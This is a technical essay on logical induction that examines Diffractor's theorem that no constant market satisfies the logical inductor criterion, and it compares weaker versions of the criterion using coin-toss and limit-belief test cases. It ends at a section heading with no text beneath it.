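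Sam Eisenstat, who has worked on the theory of logical inductors, found a mistake in this. He points out in a comment under Diffractor's post that the second statement implies the first, because a contradiction in the smaller theory would also be a contradiction in the larger one. Some branches of the tree therefore describe no possible world. With ten such statements, the true ones must all come before the false ones, so only 11 of the 1,024 combinations are possible.

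The damage is smaller than those numbers suggest. The prices of the 11 remaining combinations still add up to a dollar, so at least one of them costs no more than 1/11 of a dollar. The trader can therefore be up by $10 on level 10, $20 on level 20, and so on without limit, so the constant market still fails the criterion.

But the argument about a single world fails. A market could put 50 cents on all the statements being true, 25 cents on the first being false, 12.5 cents on the second being the first false one, and so on. In each world, the price of the true combination never falls below some fixed positive amount. This limits how many winning shares a dollar can buy, so the trader's gains are bounded in every world taken separately.

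Eisenstat repairs the argument by building the tree from sentences that "diagonalize against themselves". Like Gödel's sentence, each one refers to what the theory can prove about it, so that the theory can neither prove nor refute it, whatever the answers higher up in the tree. Both continuations of every branch then stay possible, and the argument about a single world works again. Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the 2016 paper, had already used a similar construction in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* to stop a theory from proving too much about a probability distribution that assigns probabilities to statements about itself.

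### The limit beliefs fail too

A logical inductor's prices converge to a fixed set of beliefs, P∞. A reasoner who held these beliefs from the first day and never changed them would be a constant market, so some efficient trader would exploit it. Diffractor finds it "extremely weird" that a reasoner can meet the criterion by converging to beliefs that would fail it if held from the start.

No computer could be that reasoner if the subject is arithmetic. P∞ gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. A program that could calculate P∞ even roughly could therefore sort the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do this. For the same reason, any constant market in arithmetic that a computer can calculate gets some theorem wrong forever, and a trader can exploit it without counting merely possible gains. So the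 corollary does not reveal a defect in any reasoner that somebody might build, but anyone who wants to use the criterion as a definition of rational belief has to say what is wrong with P∞.

Uniform non-dogmatism restricts the worlds in which Diffractor's trader can make unlimited gains against P∞. If a program can list the sentences along a consistent path, their limit prices all stay above some fixed ε > 0, so a dollar buys at most 1/ε shares of any of them. If ε is one thousandth, the trader never gains more than $999 in the world that path describes. Its gains are unlimited only in worlds that no program can describe, and Diffractor doubts that a reasoner should have to protect itself against those.

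A logical inductor passes where its limit fails because its prices move. Suppose the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues were run against this trader alone. On day 10, it would set prices so that the trader's order could gain at most 1/2¹⁰ dollars in any world. The day's sentence would then have to cost nearly a dollar a share, and the shares the trader bought on day 9 would have to sell for almost nothing. The trader would lose nearly a dollar a day, and its losses would soon pass any fixed bound, so the risk clause would fail. Against P∞, the trader can always sell at the price it paid.

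### What the criterion requires of the limit

Diffractor concludes that the criterion is too strong. They describe it as "a restriction on the dance of the traders as they approach the limit", rather than on the limit itself. They also report an observation by "Sam", who is probably Eisenstat, that the criterion combines two requirements and that the proofs in the 2016 paper divide the same way. The no-arbitrage condition forbids prices that let a trader gain in every possible world. The Occam condition forbids the reasoner to price anything so low that a trader could buy it and gain without limit in some possible world.

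The division roughly matches how the traders in the previous section made money. Convergence and coherence follow from the first condition, while non-dogmatism, the Occam bounds and the comparison with Solomonoff's predictor need the second. P∞ is coherent, so nobody can gain from it in every world. It fails only because of the Occam condition, which Diffractor identifies as the flaw.

Universal inductors show most clearly how much freedom the criterion leaves in the limit. Garrabrant's *Universal Inductors* (2016) defines them as a variant of logical inductors whose prices form a probability distribution every day, not only in the limit. They start with an empty deductive process and take in theorems by conditioning on them. One can picture them as predicting an endless sequence of coin tosses.

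For universal inductors, the possible limits are dense under pointwise convergence. That is, for any probability distribution over infinite sequences of tosses, any finite set of questions about the tosses, and any margin of error, some inductor's limit prices for those questions are all within that margin of the distribution's probabilities. So one inductor's limit assigns almost exactly the probabilities of fair, independent tosses to every possible result of the first hundred tosses, and another's comes as close as one likes to 99% for heads on each of them.

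The proof adds one more trader to the algorithm and gives it a far larger budget than the others. Suppose the limit price of b₁ is to be about 70 cents. The new trader buys b₁ when the price is noticeably below 70 cents and sells it when the price is noticeably above. Valued at 70 cents a share, its holdings can never lose money, because it buys for less than that and sells for more. So if x is its net worth in the worlds where b₁ is true and y its net worth in the worlds where b₁ is false, then

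0.7x + 0.3y ≥ 0.

The algorithm puts a ceiling on the trader's gains. If x can never exceed $3, then y can never fall below −$7, and a ceiling on y likewise limits how far x can fall, so the trader's risk is bounded. If the price kept returning to 60 cents, for example, the trader would keep buying shares, and its gains in the worlds where b₁ is true would have no limit. The algorithm prevents that, so the price has to settle near 70 cents.

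This supports part of Diffractor's diagnosis. On any finite list of open questions, a logical inductor can end up with almost any coherent opinion, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer one over another. But the criterion does constrain the limit as a whole, so Diffractor is wrong to suggest that it restricts only how prices approach the limit. For example, an inductor whose limit prices nearly match those of a fair coin for a hundred tosses must still come to expect heads if the coin lands heads for long enough.

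The limits are no longer dense under a stricter measure of distance that includes events depending on infinitely many tosses. A reasoner could be certain that the tosses will follow a particular infinite sequence that no computer could work out, even by guessing each toss and revising each guess finitely many times. But every universal inductor's limit gives that sequence probability 0. If the probability were positive, then after some finite number of tosses the sequence would hold more than half of the remaining probability, and always choosing the more probable next toss would give the rest of it. A computer can approximate the limit prices by guessing and revising, so it could work out the sequence in the same way, contradicting the assumption that no computer can.

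There are also far fewer inductors than possible beliefs. In a comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, Eisenstat asked whether every mixture of two inductors' limits is itself the limit of an inductor. Someone replied that not every mixture can be, because two limits can be mixed in uncountably many ways, but there are only countably many inductors and so only countably many limits. In 2016 Garrabrant listed as an open question whether the limits of any two universal inductors stay within a constant factor of each other. If they do, all inductors agree in the long run much more closely than the density result suggests.

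### Two reactions

The commenter cousin_it has raised Diffractor's result repeatedly since 2018. That year, in a comment on *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he asked Garrabrant whether the criterion should be modified because of it, and the thread contains no answer. Elsewhere he called the result "about as troublesome" as diagonalization, the self-referential method behind Gödel's theorem. In August 2026 he wrote that it had made him abandon logical induction, adding that he tends to give up whole lines of thought when he sees a deep enough problem and that this habit may sometimes serve him badly.

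The comparison with Gödel makes the problem look worse than it is. Gödel's theorem applies to every consistent theory that a computer can list and that contains enough arithmetic, so switching to another such theory doesn't avoid it. Diffractor's result depends on how one definition counts gains. That definition can be changed, and Diffractor suggests two narrower ones in the same post. Everything that Garrabrant and colleagues proved also still holds, including that their algorithm meets the criterion and that its prices converge and are calibrated. If the criterion is too strict, meeting it still guarantees those properties of the prices, and the only claim in doubt is that a rational reasoner has to meet it.

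Abram Demski replied to cousin_it in 2021 that he found the result "puzzling but far from damning". He was not sure why anyone would think it bad, but guessed that it conflicts with the intuition that a reasoner's updates should lead towards maximal knowledge. He said logical inductors fit this intuition in another way, because they eventually trust their future opinions more than their present ones. He also mentioned unpublished work on a more lenient criterion that allows constant markets.

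He relies on a property called *self-trust*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor, given enough time, learns to assign φ a probability of at least about 80% on the supposition that its own price for φ will be above 80 cents on some particular later day. This holds even if its price for φ today is only 30 cents. The reasoner treats its later price as the judgement of someone who has had longer to think, and would adopt that judgement now if it could see it.

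Self-trust shows that a logical inductor does not expect its beliefs to get worse. But the theorem compares today's beliefs with those of a later day that the reasoner will reach. P∞ is not the belief state of any day, so self-trust does not explain why P∞ should fail the criterion. It even makes the failure harder to explain, because on each day the reasoner would defer to its later beliefs, and those beliefs converge to P∞.

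### Is the fault in the beliefs or in the criterion?

One could defend the criterion by objecting that a reasoner that never changes its prices seems unable to learn, but this objection fits the coin-toss reasoner and not P∞. The coin-toss reasoner learns nothing even from a million heads in a row, while P∞'s conditional probabilities do pick up such patterns. P∞ also has no reason to change its prices when new theorems are proved, because it was certain of them from the start.

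P∞ also has the other properties that the criterion's supporters value in a limit: coherence, non-dogmatism, the Occam bounds and the advantage over Solomonoff's predictor. These are all proved for P∞ itself, so they still hold if a reasoner holds P∞ from the first day. On questions the theory can settle, P∞ is correct, so it doesn't need statistical patterns to predict the answers. Diffractor's theorem rules out both P∞ and the coin-toss reasoner, although only the coin-toss reasoner has a recognisable fault.

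A simpler trader, derived here from the definitions, strengthens the case against the criterion. Suppose the deductive process is the standard one for Peano arithmetic, in which Dₙ contains only theorems with proofs of at most n characters. On day n, the trader buys n shares of the false equation 1 + 1 + … + 1 = 0, written out with more than n characters. P∞ prices the equation at 0, so the shares are free and the trader can never lose money. The equation is too long to appear anywhere in Dₙ, so it is true in some plausible world, where the trader is up by at least n dollars on day n. The trader therefore exploits P∞, although all its shares are certain to be worthless as soon as the proofs arrive.

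This trader would also exploit an ordinary reasoner that a computer could run. A sum of ones is obviously not zero, but a reasoner that assigned these equations probability 0 as soon as it saw them would fail the criterion, because it would reject them before the deductive process had refuted them. A defender can answer that the deductive process should contain everything the reasoner has established, including the results of easy calculations. If Dₙ already refuted the equation on day n, no plausible world would make it true and the trader would gain nothing.

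That answer works for easy sums but not for P∞, which is right about every theorem from the first day. No computable deductive process can list all the theorems of arithmetic by any fixed day, so on every day there are false sentences that P∞ prices at 0 but the process has not yet refuted. The criterion therefore penalizes P∞ for being better informed than the deductive process.

The criterion allows a reasoner to hold these beliefs for a while. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether the market meets the criterion. A reasoner could therefore use the prices of P∞ for a million days, return to those of an ordinary logical inductor, and still meet it. The reasoner would fail only if it kept the better-informed prices forever.

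## Weaker versions of the criterion and what each permits

One way to permit P∞ is to keep the risk clause but count fewer gains as exploitation. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* suggests two ways to do this, and a third is to count only guaranteed gains, as in the classical Dutch book. The post gives each of its ideas a few sentences and tests neither. The results in this section therefore follow from the definitions rather than from a published source, except where someone is named.

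The original criterion rejects both the coin-toss reasoner, who never learns from the tosses, and a reasoner who holds P∞ from the first day, so the two make good test cases. A better version would accept the reasoner who holds P∞ and might still reject the coin-toss reasoner.

### An average that stays at zero

Garrabrant and colleagues note that every trade has value zero at the prices of the day on which it happens. A trader who pays 50 cents for a share priced at 50 cents is neither richer nor poorer by the market's own valuation. If the prices are coherent, that valuation is an average over all the worlds that the deductive process never rules out, weighted by the market's probabilities. If the prices also never change, the valuation of old purchases never changes either, so the total stays at zero:

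E[W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)] = 0 for every n,

where E stands for this weighted average.

Suppose a trader buys one share of b₁ from the coin-toss reasoner for 50 cents and sells it two shares of "b₁ and b₂" for 25 cents each, at no net cost. If both tosses land heads, the trader collects one dollar and owes two, so it loses a dollar. If only the first lands heads, it gains a dollar. If the first lands tails, it breaks even. The first two cases each have probability 1/4, so the trader's average profit is zero.

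A market whose prices change has no such protection, since a trader can buy low and sell high.

### Guaranteed gain

The most lenient version counts only gains that a trader makes whatever the truth turns out to be. A trader exploits the market in this sense if its risk is bounded and, for every sum G, it is up by at least G in every plausible world from some day on.

Every reasoner who settles on a coherent set of probabilities and never revises it (a coherent constant market) passes, including both test reasoners. The trader's average net worth across worlds is zero on each day, so it cannot show a profit in every world. At least one world that is never ruled out therefore shows no profit, and the trader's worst case never rises above zero. This argument needs neither the risk clause nor the limit on computing time.

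This version keeps much of what the criterion's supporters want, including convergence, coherence in the limit, provability induction and calibration. The traders sketched earlier for these properties still count as exploiting the market, because their worst-case net worth grows without bound.

The weaker criterion permits a reasoner to assign probability 0 to an undecided sentence forever. For example, a reasoner could be certain that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If it is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no proof in Peano arithmetic will refute that belief. The reasoner can believe, for each length, that no proof of that length ends in a contradiction, and still be certain that some proof does.

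A computer can reason in nearly this way. If the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues runs on the usual deductive process for arithmetic, with "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" as an extra axiom, its price for the consistency of arithmetic will fall to 0. The resulting market still passes the weaker criterion under the ordinary deductive process, which lacks the extra axiom. Every world that is plausible with the axiom is also plausible without it, so an efficient trader with guaranteed gains in all the ordinary worlds would also have them in the smaller set. The algorithm rules out such a trader, because its market cannot be exploited by any efficient trader under the process with the axiom.

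A reasoner can pass the guaranteed-gain version while pricing an undecided sentence ψ at exactly 0, but it fails that version if it later adopts ψ as an axiom by conditioning. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional probability P(φ | ψ) as 1 whenever P(ψ) is 0, which one can justify by the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. After conditioning, every sentence therefore costs a dollar, including φ and its negation. A trader can sell one share of each every day, collecting two dollars and owing only one. A logical inductor, by contrast, remains a logical inductor when it conditions on a new axiom that is consistent with the old ones.

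### Gains on a set of worlds with positive probability

Diffractor's proposal is less drastic. A trader with bounded risk would exploit the market only if the set of worlds where its gains are unlimited has positive probability under "some appropriate measure on worlds". A measure is a rule that assigns probabilities to sets of worlds. This also excludes worlds that the deductive process will later refute, since a trader has only finitely many days to gain in them.

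Diffractor's reason is that a market should not have to guard against a trader who stakes everything on a single world of probability 0.

By itself, this version of the criterion still rules out the coin-toss reasoner's constant market, whichever probability measure is chosen. In every world, Diffractor's trader has unbounded gains against fair-coin prices, and the set of all worlds has probability 1 under every measure.

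P∞ fails as well if we use its own probabilities as the measure. Solomonoff's predictor gives every string of tosses at least some fixed fraction of the string's fair-coin probability, because fair tosses are among the patterns it allows for. P∞ gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability Solomonoff's predictor gives it. So there is some c > 0 such that P∞ gives any set of toss sequences at least c times its fair-coin probability.

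Only countably many individual sequences can have positive probability under P∞. A fair coin produces one of these with probability 0, so the other sequences together have probability 1 for a fair coin and at least c under P∞. For each of these others, the price of the true string falls to 0 as the string gets longer, so a dollar buys more and more winning shares and the trader's gains grow without bound.

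Diffractor is right that no program can describe these worlds, but they could still have positive probability as a group. Similarly, a dart can land on a dartboard even though each point on the board has probability 0 of being hit.

Some constant markets do pass when their own prices supply the measure. Suppose the market gives a single world the probability a > 0, and a trader never risks more than b dollars. The average net worth is zero, so the trader's net worth x in that world satisfies

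a·x − (1 − a)·b ≤ 0,

and x can never exceed b(1 − a)/a. If a is 1% and b is one dollar, the limit is $99. A market that spreads all its probability over such worlds therefore passes, since the trader's gains are bounded in every world that counts. A market that leaves any probability over for other worlds fails, because Diffractor's trader makes unlimited gains in those.

This version therefore newly allows an odd kind of reasoner, one who is certain from the first day that every toss will land heads and remains certain forever, although the deductive process never settles a single toss. It rejects a more cautious reasoner who holds fixed the opinion that the coin is fair, and it also rejects P∞.

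### Gains that last

Diffractor's other suggestion addresses the brief peaks in their trader's net worth by requiring that net worth to tend to infinity. For every sum G, there must be a day after which the trader is always up by at least G in the world in question. That world must also remain consistent with the deductive process on every day, or there would be no later days on which to check.

Diffractor's own trader does not meet this condition, but in a comment under the post, Eisenstat sketches one that does. He believes that no constant market can satisfy this version of the criterion either. His trader builds a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and spends 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the conjunction of the first n. It chooses the sentences so that the nth conjunction costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which gets it at least one share of each conjunction for a total of at most a dollar. If all the sentences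 are true, every share pays out, and the trader's net worth rises without ever falling.

The coin-toss trader described earlier, who bets on heads every time and keeps the shares, already makes lasting gains against the coin-toss reasoner, so no search is necessary.

Against P∞ the trader has to search, because the price of a run of heads never falls that low. Eisenstat's trader tries a candidate for φₙ and watches the price of the conjunction. If the price is too high, the trader sells that conjunction and all the longer ones built on it for what it paid, since prices never change, and picks another candidate. The continuity rule makes this difficult because it forbids the trader to switch candidates at a sharp threshold. Eisenstat suggests using continuous tests that become sharper over time, so that the choices stabilize. He says turning this into a proof "seems routine", but the comment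 contains only the sketch.

The sketch also needs to restrict the candidates, which Eisenstat draws from a list of all sentences. A refutable sentence has price 0 under P∞ and so meets the price limit at once, but if the trader chooses it, no surviving world makes all the chosen sentences true. For coin tosses, it is enough to let the trader choose only between bₙ and its negation, since adding at least one of them to the conjunction so far always reduces its price by at least half.

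With that restriction, the sketch can be completed for any coherent constant market that prices coin tosses. The trader prefers bₙ if the continuation with bₙ costs at most half as much as the conjunction so far. If it costs more, the trader shifts its purchase gradually towards the negation, over a range of prices that it narrows each day. The trader stays with bₙ when the price is exactly half, and at any higher price the range eventually becomes narrow enough for it to switch completely. Each choice is therefore final after finitely many days, and from then on the trader always holds a full share of the chosen conjunction. In the world that the final choices describe, its net worth tends to infinity.

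Requiring lasting gains does solve a different problem, because it lets a reasoner reject a false sum of ones before the deductive process refutes it. A trader's gain from betting on the sum disappears once the process refutes it.

More generally, suppose a reasoner satisfies the original criterion relative to its own faster deductive process, which eventually rules out exactly the same worlds as the official one. A trader with lasting gains under the official process would also have them under the faster one, because the same worlds survive and the trader's losses are bounded in every world the faster process still leaves open. The original criterion rules out such a trader, so the reasoner passes. It may be better informed than the official process every day, provided that it keeps learning and does not start from P∞.

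### Lasting gains with positive probability

Diffractor's two conditions together admit both the coin-toss reasoner and P∞, but either condition alone excludes both. Under the combined version, a trader exploits the market if its risk is bounded and the set of worlds in which its net worth tends to infinity has positive probability. A coherent market with constant prices meets this criterion whenever those prices define the probability measure.

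The proof uses Fatou's lemma, a standard result about averages. It applies to quantities that are never negative, and says that the average of their long-run lower limit is no greater than the lower limit of their averages. Let Xₙ be the trader's net worth after n days, and suppose it is never below −b in any surviving world. Then Xₙ + b is never negative, and its average is exactly b every day. Fatou's lemma gives

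E[lim inf (Xₙ + b)] ≤ lim inf E[Xₙ + b] = b.

If Xₙ tended to infinity on a set of worlds with positive probability, the left side would be infinite. But it is at most b, so the set must have probability 0.

For example, suppose a trader risks at most one dollar, and its net worth tends to infinity in worlds with a combined probability of 1%. On some late enough day, it would be up by at least $999 in most of those worlds, and so with a probability of more than 0.5%. But the trader's one-dollar stake plus its net worth is never negative and averages one dollar, so it can reach $1,000 with a probability of at most 0.1%.

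This reasoning limits how probable large gains can be on any one day. Diffractor's trader stays within that limit. Against fair-coin prices, its chance of being up by 2ᵐ − 1 dollars on a given day at level m is exactly 1/2ᵐ. It reaches large gains in every world because those gains come on different days in different worlds.

An ordinary gambler couldn't do this, because each bet is settled before the next and a lost stake is gone. Someone who brings one dollar to a fair casino and can't borrow has at most one chance in a thousand of ever holding $1,000. In Diffractor's example, the deductive process never settles the tosses, so the trader can sell an unsettled bet for what it paid and put the same dollar on the next string. Reselling bets this way gives the trader no advantage if its gains are required to last.

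The risk clause is necessary too. Suppose that on each day n a trader adjusts its position to n·2ⁿ sold shares of "the first n tosses are all heads". At fair-coin prices, it has received a net total of n dollars by then. In any world where at least one of those tosses is tails, it owes nothing on the shares, so its net worth is n dollars. Its net worth therefore grows without bound in every world except the one where all tosses are heads. Its enormous losses in that world keep the average at zero.

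The combined version newly allows the coin-toss reasoner to keep the same opinion forever. If the market's own prices are used as the measure, it also allows a coherent constant market everything that the guaranteed-gain version does, including assigning probability 0 to an undecided sentence. A trader can collect any number of free shares in that sentence, but the market's prices give probability 0 to the worlds where those shares pay out.

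### Which measure?

*A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) replaces the prices of sentences with a probability measure over a space of possible worlds. A world may be a truth assignment, as before, or a sequence of real numbers. The deductive process becomes a shrinking series of closed sets, each containing the worlds still possible on that day. A trader's portfolio can be any continuous function of the world, and its cost is the average payment under the day's measure. Kosoy leaves out all limits on computation.

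In this setting, a market *dominates* a trader if the trader's net worths, over all days and all worlds still possible on each day, are either unbounded below or bounded above. This is the negation of the original definition of exploitation, which requires bounded losses and unbounded gains. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of traders, some market dominates them all. Each day, the market can choose a measure concentrated on the worlds in which the combined portfolio pays most. The portfolio's price then equals its maximum payout, so the day's trade cannot make a profit in any remaining world.

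Kosoy uses measures to set prices, not to decide which gains matter. A single possible world is still enough to satisfy the gain clause, so Diffractor's trader defeats a constant measure under which the tosses are fair. Keeping prices coherent every day is therefore no substitute for weakening the gain clause. However, Kosoy's definition of cost makes the average net worth zero at the day's prices, so the argument from Fatou's lemma also applies to constant markets in this more general setting.

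The test is too easy to pass if the measure is the market's own prices, though they are the obvious choice. A reasoner's losses then don't count in any possibility to which it gives no probability, so it can pass by being dogmatic.

Judging every reasoner by one outside measure has the opposite fault, because the choice of measure settles in advance which opinions are acceptable. Suppose the judge's measure is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the reasoner's prices are those of a fair coin. For each m, a trader buys one share of "at least 60% of the first m tosses are heads". At fair-coin prices these shares cost less than $50 in total, because the probability of so many heads shrinks exponentially as m grows. (The trader has time to write out the sentences if it adds a toss only when the number of days has doubled.) Under the judge's measure, the law of large numbers implies that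 all but finitely many of the sentences are true with probability 1. The trader's net worth therefore tends to infinity, and the reasoner fails. If the two coins are swapped, a similar trader defeats the reasoner.

Solomonoff's predictor is less partial, since it gives some weight to every pattern a computer can generate. But it gives probability 0 to the set of all completions of Peano arithmetic. If we used it as the measure, the worlds that the deductive process never rules out would together have probability 0. No trader could then exploit any reasoner, so a reasoner could deny that 1 + 1 = 2 and still satisfy the weaker criterion.

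The limit beliefs of a logical inductor, P∞, avoid this problem because they form a probability measure over exactly the worlds consistent with the theory. Using P∞ as the measure also gives the desired result in both test cases. P∞ itself passes, and the coin-toss reasoner fails because P∞ gives positive probability to the world in which every toss is heads, where a trader who bets on heads makes lasting gains. This choice also restores non-dogmatism, since P∞ gives every unrefuted sentence a positive probability, and a trader can therefore exploit a constant market that prices such a sentence at 0.

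This is the most promising choice of measure, but it has two weaknesses. Different logical inductors have different limits, and one inductor's limit might fail the criterion when the measure is another's limit. If the limits of any two inductors stayed within a constant factor of each other, they would agree about which sets of worlds have probability 0, and the choice between them would not matter. Garrabrant's open question about universal inductors is whether they do.

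The other weakness is that a version borrowing P∞ needs a reason why a reasoner with different opinions should be judged by those probabilities. The original criterion needs no measure, because it treats every plausible world alike. The reason cannot be that P∞ comes from a process that meets the original criterion if the new version is supposed to correct that criterion.

The table gives the results for the two test reasoners, assuming that the market assigns prices to coin tosses that the deductive process never settles.

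| What counts as exploitation, besides bounded risk | Coin-toss reasoner | P∞ held from the first day | Behaviour newly allowed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited gains across plausible worlds (original) | Fails | Fails | None | Diffractor's proof |
| Guaranteed gain in every plausible world | Passes | Passes | Giving an undecided sentence probability 0 forever | Zero average net worth |
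| Unlimited gains with positive probability, by the market's own prices | Fails | Fails | Lasting certainty that every toss is heads | Diffractor's trader, applied to whole sets of worlds |
| Lasting gain in some surviving world | Fails | Fails | Rejecting false sentences before the deductive process does | Eisenstat's sketch, completed here for coin tosses |
| Lasting gain with positive probability, by the market's own prices | Passes | Passes | Ignoring every pattern in the tosses | Fatou's lemma |
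| Lasting gain with positive probability, by P∞ | Fails | Passes | Holding P∞ from the first day | Fatou's lemma and uniform non-dogmatism |

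## The reply that the two versions agree for reasoners who must handle any evidence

Abram Demski agrees that the criterion could be weaker, but he thinks weakening it would make little difference. In his 2021 reply to cousin_it, he described "weak logical induction", a more lenient version that permits constant markets. He sees no intuitive reason to define rationality by the original criterion instead of this one. He thinks a broader standard is better unless the stricter one provides something people want.

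His confidence comes from a theorem about methods. A method is a rule that takes what the deductive process has established so far and returns the day's prices. The same method produces different markets when run on the theorems of arithmetic, the theorems of set theory or the results of coin tosses. A method is *universal* under a criterion if its market meets that criterion on every deductive process. As Demski remembers the theorem, every method that is universal under the weak criterion is also universal under the original one, including methods that no computer could carry out.

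If so, the two criteria give different results for individual markets but the same results for general-purpose reasoners. The weak criterion would add only methods tailored to particular deductive processes, and Demski says that such tailoring "replaces induction with simple foreknowledge". A reasoner who holds P∞ from the first day fits that description, because its prices are right about every theorem of arithmetic even though it learned none of them from the deductive process.

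Demski also thinks the 2016 paper made a mistake by focusing on one process at a time, because logical induction is interesting only for being universal. He thinks the paper may also have chosen the wrong criterion, but that the damage is minimal if people want the universal version anyway.

### The evidence for the theorem

The public evidence is Demski's comment and a short exchange below it. He says Sam Eisenstat did most of the work to find the proof. He twice qualifies the theorem with "iirc" (if I recall correctly), and says it may have needed more technical assumptions. He says the weak criterion permits constant markets, but doesn't define it.

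A reader asked Demski to write it up. He agreed that he should, but said he had a lot of other things to write up. He added that the criterion needed a better name, because several ideas had been called weak logical induction. Somebody later asked whether the write-up existed, and he said it did not yet. No published version seems to have followed.

Demski and Eisenstat both know the theory well, so the report deserves to be taken seriously. But others have not seen the proof and cannot look up the criterion it concerns, so they cannot check it. They can still test the claim on the weaker versions whose definitions are known.

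### Why a reasoner should handle any process

The definition in the 2016 paper tests a market against one deductive process. A program with a built-in proof search for Peano arithmetic can therefore be a logical inductor over the theorems of arithmetic, even if it ignores all other evidence, such as coin tosses fed to it. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does better, because it takes the deductive process as an input and meets the criterion for any process it receives.

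A constant market keeps the same prices whatever evidence it receives. Suppose it always prices b₁, "the first toss lands heads", at 60 cents. If the process reports heads on day 10, a trader can buy a share every day from then on and make a guaranteed 40 cents on each. If it reports tails, the trader can sell a share every day and keep the 60 cents. A price of one dollar is safe only if the process reports heads, and a price of zero only if it reports tails. A constant market therefore cannot be universal, even under the guaranteed-gain version, which counts only profits that a trader makes in every plausible world.

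Universality also suggests an answer to the complaint that the original criterion counts merely possible gains. Suppose a trader is up $1,000 on day 50, but only in worlds where the first ten tosses land heads, and the process never reports the tosses. A second process is identical up to day 50 but then reports ten heads, so the trader really collects the $1,000. A reasoner who does not know which process it faces cannot dismiss the gain as merely possible. This is the best intuitive reason to expect a theorem like the one Demski remembers.

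Garrabrant uses "universal" in a different but related sense, for inductors that start with an empty deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor each day on everything a second process has established produces a logical inductor for both processes together. Their proof requires the second process's output to be computable in polynomial time. An inductor that starts with an empty process can therefore serve as a method for any process that is quick enough to compute, while Demski's definition also covers slower ones.

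### A reasoner who is stubborn about one sentence

The following example, derived here from the definitions, tests the claim on the guaranteed-gain version. Let S be the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent". A new method is built from a universal logical inductor. Until the deductive process proves or refutes S, the method uses the inductor's probabilities conditional on not-S. From then on, it uses the inductor's own probabilities. It behaves like someone who is convinced that arithmetic is inconsistent but will change their mind if proved wrong.

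Suppose first that the process settles S, for instance by adding S as an axiom on day 1,000. The method's prices then differ from the inductor's on only 999 days. Changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market meets the original criterion, so this market meets it, and therefore meets the guaranteed-gain version too.

The theorem on finite changes covers only prices that a computer can calculate, which include the stubborn method's prices but not those of P∞. If a reasoner used all the prices of P∞ for a million days, as imagined earlier, traders could keep consulting those old prices to find out which sentences are theorems. For the theorem to apply, the reasoner would have to borrow prices for only a finite list of sentences each day.

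If the process never settles S, the method uses probabilities conditional on not-S forever. This happens with the ordinary process for Peano arithmetic, provided the theory proves nothing false. In that case, by the theorem on conditioning, the resulting market meets the original criterion relative to an enlarged process that includes not-S from the first day.

A trader with guaranteed unlimited gains under the real process would be up by any given sum in every plausible world from some day on. It would be up by that sum in the worlds where S is false, which are the only plausible worlds under the enlarged process. Its losses would have the same limit there too, so it would exploit the market relative to the enlarged process. The theorem on conditioning rules this out. The stubborn method therefore passes the guaranteed-gain version on this process as well, and is universal under it. (This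 leaves aside processes that contradict themselves, which eventually rule out every world.)

But it fails the original criterion, because its price for S sinks to 0. The conditional price of S is the price of "S and not-S" divided by the price of not-S. Early on it may be above 0, because the inductor may not yet price the contradiction at 0. For example, if "S and not-S" costs 1 cent and not-S costs 40 cents, the conditional price of S is 2.5 cents. In the long run the price of the contradiction goes to 0, while the price of not-S stays above some positive number because the process never refutes not-S. The process never refutes S either, so letting the price of S sink to 0 violates non-dogmatism.

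The two universal criteria therefore differ if "weak" means guaranteed gain. A computer could run the stubborn method, so the disagreement does not depend on uncomputable reasoners. The method is also not tailored to a single process. It makes the same mistake on every process that leaves S open, updates on whatever each process establishes, and needs no advance information about whether S will be settled. Its fault is dogmatism rather than foreknowledge, and the same fault made the guaranteed-gain version look too lenient for individual markets.

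Another version that permits constant markets counts a trader's lasting gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. If the probabilities come from the market's own limit prices, the stubborn method passes again. Those prices give probability 0 to the set of worlds where S is true, so a trader with lasting gains in a set of positive probability would have them in some world where S is false. That trader would exploit the conditioned market, which no trader can do. If the probabilities come from the limit of the original inductor, the worlds where S is true have positive probability. A trader who buys another share of S each time its price halves makes lasting gains in those worlds, so the stubborn method fails, as it should.

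### A reasoner who only conditions

One could reply that any sensible weak criterion would exclude such dogmatism. But a second method, also derived here, is not dogmatic. It is an ideal Bayesian with a very good prior, namely the limit beliefs of a universal inductor, in Garrabrant's sense, that has been given no evidence. Each day it conditions those beliefs on everything the deductive process has established, and it changes them for no other reason.

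The forum post *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers a reasoner of this type, which conditions on the first digits of a mathematical constant written in binary. The reasoner gives the true sequence of digits positive probability from the start, so once it has seen enough of the first digits, it gives high probability to the true value of a distant digit.

It also passes the guaranteed-gain version on every consistent process. By uniform non-dogmatism, there is some ε > 0 such that the prior gives at least ε to everything the process has established, however long the process runs. Suppose a trader is never down by more than b dollars in any plausible world. Whenever the process rules out a world, stop counting there and keep the trader's last net worth in it. Each day's trades average zero over the worlds that are still plausible, so the average over all worlds, weighted by the prior, stays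 at zero. The worlds already ruled out have a total probability of at most 1 − ε, and the trader was down by at most b in each. In the remaining worlds, its average net worth is therefore at most

b(1 − ε)/ε.

If ε is 1% and the trader risks one dollar, this comes to $99. The trader's worst-case gain cannot exceed the average gain, so a guaranteed gain cannot be unlimited. By Fatou's lemma, a lasting gain also has probability 0.

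If a process never establishes anything, this reasoner has nothing to condition on, so its prices stay constant. It therefore fails the original criterion, by the result in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*. No computer could implement this reasoner, but Demski remembers the theorem as applying to methods "computable or not".

Anyone who wants a weaker criterion will find this case more attractive than the stubborn method. Many people would call a reasoner rational if it began with a coherent prior, gave every consistent theory a chance and updated on everything it saw. Both weaker versions accept such a reasoner as a universal method, and only the original criterion rejects it.

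### What a written proof would have to supply

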